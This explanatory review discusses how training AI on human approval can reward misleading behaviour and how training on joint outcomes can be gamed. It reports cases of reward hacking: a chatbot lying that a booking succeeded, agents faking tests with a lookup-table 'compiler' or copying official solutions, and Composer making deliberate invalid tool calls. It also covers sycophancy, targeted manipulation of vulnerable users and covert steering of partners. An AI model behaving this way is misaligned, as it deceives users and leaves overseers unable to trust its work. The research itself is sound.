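Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving it to the reading model, although the average passage had about 5,000. They had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that the cuts had made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models received no passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

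A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training can only make its arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

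The rerun covered only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the original code had truncated about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused people, but they did not retrain that model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this and presents the set-up as standard practice.

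The 2024 study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about cases where the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the agent has little chance of being right. If the control run used the same shortened passages, the lack of information wasn't enough to make the model persuasive without the flawed reward. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly it shows up when developers train on the judgements of paid evaluators.

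### Why hiding errors can pay

People who work with an agent often see only part of what it does. A programmer might read a coding agent's summary and skip the hundreds of commands behind it. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions, in an example where an agent installs software and the person judging it sees only a log.

The agent can discard a command's error messages by adding a short instruction to it. If an installation then fails, the log contains nothing instead of an error. The log would also contain nothing if the agent had never tried, so the person has to guess which happened.

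In their model, the person chooses between logs according to how good each one seems on average, given what they believe could have produced it. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $O(s)$ is what the person saw of it, $B$ is how likely they think each possible version of events $s'$ is, and $G$ is how much they would value that version if they knew it was true. If they see everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$.

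Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the person, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because they will go on to rely on software that isn't there. The installation works half the time. An agent that reports errors is worth $\tfrac12(6) + \tfrac12(-5) = 0.5$ on average, while one that hides them is worth $\tfrac12(6) + \tfrac12(-6) = 0$. But suppose the person sees only an empty log after a hidden error, and thinks it is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. They value the empty log at −3, so the agent that hides errors seems to be worth $\tfrac12(6) + \tfrac12(-3) = 1.5$. Training on this person's approval would favour the agent that hides errors, even though it is worse for them.

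With these numbers, the agent stops gaining from hiding failures once the person is more than five-sixths sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the person is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. The agent would do best not to try, which is worth 0, but the person would value the empty log at −5.4. An open attempt is worth −3.9, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail.

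Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the first case deceptive inflation. An agent does this if it makes people overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best possible agent's, and so looks better to them. The second case is overjustification, where an agent does worse work to stop people from underestimating what it does. Their analogy is a student who meets an adviser for one hour a week and spends the whole hour proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

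They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and RLHF settles on a worse agent that it ranks above the best one, then that agent must show at least one of these two failures. The proof doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone, only that it learns from a score that depends on how things look.

One remedy that researchers have tested is to build the person's beliefs into the training procedure. In four small test cases with a simulated person, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action every time, and the adjusted version chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the person's judgements didn't contain enough information to tell a successful installation with suppressed errors from one where errors weren't suppressed. To use the method, developers would also have to know what each person believes when they see an empty log, which can differ between people. A person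 who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not be fooled, even if they saw none of the work.

### Training on the partner's own ratings

Paid evaluators judge answers written for other people, and the agent usually knows nothing about the evaluators. When developers train an agent on ratings from its users, those users judge their own conversations, and the agent may have learned a good deal about them. User ratings are useful to developers because they are free, come from real work, and reflect what individual users want.

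In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll (also a critic of the study by Wen and colleagues) and others simulated this kind of training. They began with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones, then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

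One of their scenarios is close to the software installation Lang and colleagues describe. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded, carried on as though it hadn't tried yet, or questioned whether they should go, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

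In another scenario, users described a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling, that they wanted to continue. When users gave good ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the habit. Most real people would probably not reward that, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some users did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

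A small share is enough because the chatbot can treat people differently. Let $q$ be the share of users who reward harmful replies. The average reward is

$$\bar R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{others}} + q\,R_{\text{rewarding}}$$

If the chatbot couldn't tell the groups apart, encouraging everyone would lose more from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. Once it can tell them apart, it can give each group whatever that group rewards, raising one term without lowering the other. A smaller $q$ gives the chatbot fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive remains.

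Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using another language model to remove conversations that looked harmful before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot scored about the same as before on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness). The safety training improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. Harmful behaviour also increased after training in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

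All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that some were unrealistic. In one scenario, they designed the users to enjoy the harmful action and so rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The experiments show how training on such ratings would affect a model, but not how often real people give them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Some evidence about real people comes from April 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and could see by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next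 day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent information. OpenAI already trained its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says each change may have played a part, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

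OpenAI's checks before release also relied on approval. It gave the new version to a small share of users, and their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product all seemed positive. Some expert testers, who had spent more time with the model and knew how it was meant to behave, said correctly that it felt slightly off. But the required checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Since approval was part of both the training and the test, the test was likely to miss problems that came from training the model to win approval.

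OpenAI now commits to blocking a release over problems such as sycophancy and deception, even when user data look good. In its first post about the rollback, quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor, whose suggestion model learns from presses of the Tab key, has since applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day. Cursor trains on real sessions because, it argues, developers can simulate a computer quite accurately,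 but not the person using it.

When Cursor compared versions on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and were measured by the company that sells the product, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates. Still, an edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because someone kept it after having some chance to run the code.

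The agent also found ways to score well without helping. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as bad examples.

The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Each question could look sensible on its own, because a good partner asks when instructions are unclear. But the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor saw the drop in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

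Both tricks exploited the gap between human judgement and the training reward, which Cursor computed from users' behaviour. Neither relied on convincing users that bad work was good. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of training exposes such tricks, because people trying to get work done complain when an agent cheats, and each complaint works like a bug report. That seems right for problems that users notice. But a programmer who keeps a plausible edit without noticing its flaw doesn't complain, and the edit counts as a success for as long as the flaw stays hidden.

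Feedback on Composer currently arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, but on finished results.

### Whether people like conversations that may harm them

People sometimes rate conversations highly when they have reason not to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations without researchers reading individual ones.

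Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's conspiracy theory, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote a complete script for the user to send to a romantic interest. Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance. About 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with almost none of those on software development.

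The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of harm and in every subject area they checked.

The share of positive ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs that people had already been harmed by acting on Claude's words or adopting its value judgements. Many of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The share stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Most of them still held the beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

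These data show how ratings and harm are correlated, but not that the harmful parts caused the ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. Part of the drop in ratings among those who acted also comes from the method, because the researchers' signs of harm in those cases often included the person's expressions of regret.

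Other research suggests that agreeable answers can have harmful effects after the conversation ends. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others. It also cites a finding that people readily take personal advice from chatbots but their well-being does not improve.

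Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model fitted to people's choices, that was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers optimises more strongly for the model's score, but the share of disempowering answers did not change much. So this model did not reward such answers, as raw thumbs-up data might, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the program that labelled the answers was inconsistent.

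Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been falling from one generation of its models to the next, but that the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were giving ratings. The decline in sycophancy makes it harder to attribute the rise to sycophantic training alone.

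### Would better approval fix the problem?

Defenders of approval can answer that these failures come from crude feedback, such as a thumbs-up given before someone has had a chance to test an answer. Anderson and colleagues argue something similar about chatbots that people ask for life advice. They think training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, as with code that either runs or doesn't, but goes wrong when the answer someone wants to hear differs from the one that would help them.

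They propose that developers keep listening to users but also offer at least one optional mode trained on later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose between a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them, and could always overrule the AI's advice.

The evidence partly supports this reply. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues tests it fairly directly, since the reward model still learned from ordinary people's preferences, and the trained agent became much more accurate once both models could see the passage. Before the GPT-4o release, the testers with the most experience of the model were the ones who sensed a problem. Claude users who had seen the results of their actions gave lower ratings than those who had not, although the method itself produces part of that difference. This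 suggests that people rating in hindsight would catch some of the mistakes they miss when rating immediately.

Waiting for outcomes has drawbacks, however. A developer can collect millions of immediate ratings a day, whereas a result that arrives six months later is hard to trace to one conversation and may depend on many other things. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that training tends to drift towards whichever signal is plentiful. The delay may be short for a coding agent, because tests can fail within minutes, but it could be years for career advice.

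A longer wait could also give an agent more time to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training over long conversations. When they trained with up to ten steps, they didn't see significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two, but the training was so unstable that the result is weak evidence either way.

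Waiting longer to collect a rating helps only if the person learns the truth in the meantime, as when someone finds out that a program doesn't work. Lang and colleagues' agent gains from hiding errors for as long as its partner can't see them, whether the partner gives a rating after a minute or a month. The Claude users who had come to believe in conspiracies had already acted on their beliefs, sometimes with serious consequences, and they still rated those conversations well.

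## How training on joint outcomes works and where it fails

Unlike a rating, a measured result, such as the number of dishes a pair delivers or the time they take to fix a bug, doesn't depend on whether the person has been misled.

### The shared reward

Training on joint outcomes means searching for the agent's policy $\pi^R$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)\right]$$

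As before, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a dish delivered 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of a dish delivered now. The person's action is $a^H_t$, the agent's is $a^R_t$, and $R$ is now a reward they share. The game lasts $T$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything the agent can't fix in advance, including what the person does. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses this objective for teams in Overcooked, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum without the discount.

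A possible worry is that a shared reward credits the agent for work the person would have done anyway. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, show why this often doesn't matter. They trained a language model inside a group with three other models that stayed fixed, and wanted to reward it for what it added, meaning the group's result with the model minus the group's result without it. Their training method makes $K$ attempts at the same question and reinforces the attempts that beat the average. If $R_j$ is the group's reward on attempt $j$ and $b$ is what the others would have scored alone, the signal for attempt $j$ is

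$$(R_j - b) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}(R_l - b) = R_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}R_l$$

The $b$ cancels, so nobody has to find out how the others would have done alone.

Whether an agent is trained on the group's score or its own does matter. Feng and colleagues compared how well models did alone with how much they added to a group, and found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 comparisons. Training on the group's result produced the best collaborator in 21 of 24 settings and raised the group's performance by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average. Training on the model's own result sometimes improved the model and made the group worse. All the partners were AI models, but the finding is consistent with the interception game, where the agent with the highest individual score left its human partners with the lowest.

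### A stand-in for the person

The objective is an average over the person's behaviour, but training takes far more play than a person could supply. So the developer has to use a substitute for the person, and the agent learns to do well with that substitute.

The easiest stand-in for a human partner is a copy of the agent. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues, who introduced Other-Play in 2020, use a game with ten levers to explain what goes wrong. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. If they pull the same one, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers look alike and have a reward of 1, while the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

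In self-play, the agent starts by pulling levers at random. By luck it matches its copy on, say, the fourth lever slightly more often than on the others, so training makes it pull that lever more often. The copy runs on the same network, so it changes in the same way, and matches on the fourth lever become more likely still. This continues until both pull the fourth lever every time and earn a perfect score. An agent trained from a different random start might settle on the seventh lever. These two agents would score zero together, even though each scores perfectly with its own copy. A newcomer who knows only the rules and guesses among the nine better levers matches either agent one time in nine.

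Zhang and colleagues trained a set of agents by self-play in a simulated kitchen and looked at what each did when holding an onion just below the right-hand pot. Some tended to step left and others tended to move up towards the pot, and either habit works with a partner that expects it.

Other-Play changes the training game so that arbitrary habits stop paying. Before each game, the procedure relabels one player's view at random, using only relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. The agent then maximises

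$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of allowed relabellings and $\phi(\pi)$ is the copy as it plays under one of them. The fourth lever for one player is now a random one of the nine for the other, so choosing it earns 1/9 on average. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its kind. The agent learns to pull that, which is also what a sensible stranger would do.

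In Hanabi, the relabelling swaps colours, which prevents a hint about red from acquiring a secret meaning that a hint about blue doesn't have. But swapping colours doesn't discourage conventions that treat every colour alike, such as the one that baffled some human players, in which a hint about any colour means the partner should discard their fifth card.

### Training with many kinds of partner

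Another approach is to give the agent a crowd of partners. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of partner policies, the agent maximises its average result with a partner drawn at random:

$$J_{\text{pop}}(\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^P \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi^R, \pi^P)\big]$$

An agent that always pulls the fourth lever does badly here, because most of its partners pull a different one. The hard part is choosing the partners in $\mathcal{P}$. A common method is to train several agents by self-play from different random starts, then add saved versions of each from early, middle and late in its training. The early versions are useful because they play badly, as some people do.

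Zhang and colleagues varied the game's layout as well as the partners. They first trained a population of agents by self-play across thousands of generated layouts, then froze these agents and trained a new one to work with them, again across many layouts. They also trained the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's actions.

A simple foraging game shows why variety in both environments and partners matters in training. Two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained by self-play on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

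Seventy-three participants played Overcooked with six agents in two kitchens. Four of the agents had trained on those kitchens, but Zhang and colleagues' agent had not. People still scored significantly higher with it than with any other agent, and rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Training on scores alone produced a partner that people also liked, as it did with the agent that sorts its partners into playing styles.

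No set of simulated partners covers everything that people do. Sheng and Paleja point out that the problem grows with every person added to the team, because the agent must also adapt to how the people coordinate with each other. They also warn that training with a wide range of partners can produce an agent that plays safely and adequately with everyone but doesn't help any team find its best way of playing.

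### Measuring instead of asking

The strongest reason to measure results is that people can misjudge them, even when the work is their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and who supplied 246 real tasks that needed doing, such as bug reports and feature requests. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. With AI, most used the Cursor code editor and the Claude models of the time. The researchers measured

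$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured result was that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI ($S$ = +19%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

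The programmers logged their own task times, so both those times and the estimates of how AI affected their speed came from them. Estimating the effect was harder because it meant imagining an afternoon's work without AI, whereas logging a task only meant remembering how they had spent the afternoon. Random assignment supplies the missing comparison. A company that had rewarded its tool for how much faster users felt would have recorded a success.

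The trial is now out of date as a guide to what AI does for programmers. It used tools from February to June 2025, and the size of the slowdown was uncertain even then, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a larger follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

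METR considers these figures unreliable, for a reason that matters to anyone who wants to measure outcomes instead of asking people. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put people off too. Tasks had also become harder to time because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran.

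People's own estimates of how much AI helps them haven't become much more reliable since then. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable it had made their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects that people use AI for extra, low-value tasks that it does quickly. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

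METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI partners on one task and does not show how either compares with working alone. The design does suit developers, who usually want to know whether a new version of an agent makes its users more effective than the old one did.

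### Rewarding a group for agreeing

A team that can't agree often can't act, but rewarding AI agents for consensus often made them less accurate in preliminary experiments by Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025). *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* mentions this result only in a footnote, without figures, so it suggests a risk but doesn't show how large the effect is.

This could happen in one of their tasks, where agents see four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9 and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is U and 9, because only an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 could break the rule. If a partner suggests turning over the 8, the idea sounds sensible, but nothing behind that card could break the rule. An agent rewarded for agreement still gains by accepting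 the suggestion.

Nath and Krishnaswamy instead trained agents on the task reward, plus a penalty for answering differently when told that the partner's suggestion couldn't help. The penalty discourages an agent from changing its answer just because its partner made a suggestion. These agents reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the card task, against 0.82 for the next best method, and their discussions produced more new shared solutions. The partner was another language model, though, and people may react differently to a teammate that resists their ideas.

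### Passing the tests without doing the job

In Wen and colleagues' control run, training on true correctness raised accuracy without making mistakes much more convincing. The run relied on questions with known answers, which most work doesn't have. Software developers usually rely on automated tests, and an agent can pass those tests without building what the developer wanted.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference by writing two sets of tests for each of 30 programs, from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. The agent could see and run tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features, without adding any requirement. For a database, the visible tests might check that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden one does both in a single query. The gap is

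$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 points lower. Gaps also widened with the size of the program, and the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

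Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't get the parts to work together leaves the same gap as one that games the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if they lacked skill. But some agents clearly gamed the tests, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that compiled nothing and looked up the expected answers in a table. A developer who sees only the visible tests would mistake both kinds of failure for success.

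In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate cheating in the records of 3,810 attempts in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. They used language models as judges and counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly used a specific trick that bore on its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects, the most common trick was finding the official solution in the project's saved history and using it.

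| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The newest models reversed a steep rise. Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the models ran with different set-ups and some had easier access to the solutions than others. A 2025 audit they cite suggests that the set-up can matter a lot. It found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of research tasks and in 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

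Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Training based only on passes would have scored the more honest model lower.

Blocking a trick is harder than spotting it. In three repairs, Luo and colleagues found that closing the route an agent had used could leave another route to the same solution. They had to patch each task, run new attempts and inspect the ones that passed. Their final patches worked against every attempt they tried.

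Neither study measured a joint outcome, because no person worked beside the agents. The lesson still applies to human-AI pairs in software, because they are often scored with the same tests. If the person doesn't read the code, a shared reward for passing tests also rewards the agent for code that passes without working correctly, which misleads the person.

### Steering the person

An agent trained on joint outcomes can raise the shared score by changing how its human partner behaves. The person's next action $a^H_{t+1}$ depends partly on the agent's action $a^R_t$, and training reinforces any action that leads to more reward, even if its only use is its effect on the person.

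Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan showed in 2023 that agents can learn to steer human partners from records of people playing with each other. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on existing data without any new play. The records did not have to include a successful example of one player steering another. The agent combined pieces of ordinary behaviour to lead people who were playing poorly towards better play. When it also had a model of the person's strategy, it could change that strategy, not just the person's next move.

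Sheng and Paleja make steering an explicit goal of training. They build a pool of simulated teams, give each team $m$ a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1 based on its results, and train a model to estimate how much the current game resembles each team's style. If $p_t(m)$ is that resemblance at time $t$, the estimated quality of the game so far is

$$Q(h_t) = \sum_{m} p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of the game. The agent earns a bonus whenever the estimate rises over the next $\Delta$ steps:

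$$r^{\text{steer}}_t = \max\big(Q(h_{t+\Delta}) - Q(h_t),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a strong reference team scores 0.9 and a weak one scores 0.3. If the current game looks 20% like the strong team and 80% like the weak one, $Q$ is 0.42. If a few moves later it looks 60% like the strong team, $Q$ rises to 0.66 and the agent receives the increase, 0.24, as a bonus. Training adds this bonus to the ordinary reward for meals. Sheng and Paleja tested the method with simulated partners and with 30 people, in teams of two people and one agent. It improved team performance over rival methods.

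The bonus creates its own risk of reward hacking. It rewards every rise in $Q$ and doesn't penalize falls, so an agent could in principle collect it repeatedly by letting the game get worse and then recovering. The reward for meals should discourage this, since wasted time means fewer meals. When Sheng and Paleja tried a simpler bonus for handing items over, agents exploited it in a similar way, passing items back and forth without getting any closer to a meal.

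Steering can also look a lot like good teamwork. In experiments published in 2016 and 2017, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues had people and a robot carry a table out of a room together. One of the two ways to hold the table was better for the team, but people often began with the other. The researchers described each person by an adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that they switch to the robot's way after seeing it persist. The robot has to estimate $\alpha$ from what the person does.

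Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to be flexible, with $\alpha = 0.8$, or stubborn, with $\alpha = 0.1$. It tries the better way, and the person refuses to switch. A stubborn person would refuse 90% of the time and a flexible one 20% of the time, so the robot now puts the chance that the person is stubborn at $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or 82%. After another refusal, that chance rises to 95%, and the robot gains more by giving in and moving the table out the way the person prefers.

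Teams with this robot did better than teams whose robot followed the person, because this robot led flexible people to the better way to do the task. People also kept more trust in it than in a robot that always insisted on its own way. Some influence can therefore raise the team's score without reducing the person's trust.

### When influence is legitimate

The table-carrying robot changed how people did something they already wanted to do, but training on joint outcomes is much harder to justify when an agent can change what people want. In Laidlaw and colleagues' assistance game, the reward depends on the person's goal $\theta$, which the assistant has to infer. If the assistant could also alter $\theta$, it could persuade someone who wants a castle that they would be happy with a hut, then receive full reward for building the hut. Holding the assistant to the person's original goal would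 prevent this, but it would also penalise the assistant for helping someone notice that their original plan was bad.

The robot also influenced people openly. They could see which way it was turning the table and could refuse effectively. An agent that stands in a doorway so that its partner has to pass ingredients over the counter may get the same result, but the partner never learns that they had a choice. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it. The robot could say that its way was better without weakening its influence, but an agent that exaggerates the risk of a rival plan would weaken its influence by admitting it.

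This test is too strict for small things. People step aside in corridors or slow down to get others to hurry, and nobody expects an explanation. Asking someone afterwards whether they mind is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because successful influence can change their answer, as it may have done for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversations well. A stricter standard makes sense where the stakes are high or the influence would be hard to undo.

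The argument for steering also depends on the agent being right. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose a task in which one way of carrying the table was better, and Sheng and Paleja's quality scores come from a game with an exact count of meals. An agent trained on whether software tests pass would steer programmers towards passing tests, and it might discourage them from reading the code, since reading takes time and sometimes leads to changes that break a test.

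### Costs that the score leaves out

The sum in the objective stops at step $T$, so it excludes anything that happens to the person afterwards. Increasing $T$ helps only to a limited extent because the objective discounts later outcomes. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per working day, a loss after a year of 250 working days is weighted at about 8% of its size.

Lost skill is a likely example of such a loss. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Their practice scores were 48% higher than those of students without it, but on a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version gave hints, which teachers had helped to design, instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm. Someone choosing between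 the two chatbots by practice scores would have picked the better one, but would also have approved the harmful one if it had been the only option.

Experts, not just students, may lose skills when they rely on AI. A 2025 study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland gives some evidence of this. After the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The programmers who wouldn't do METR's tasks without AI are even weaker evidence of skill loss, since people also refuse to give up tools that are simply useful.

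An AI teammate can create extra work for people outside the team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers produced more code, but only part of the gain reached finished software. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review changes, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a similar pattern in another study, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. A reward based on the code that one programmer and one agent produce would ignore the reviewer's extra hours.

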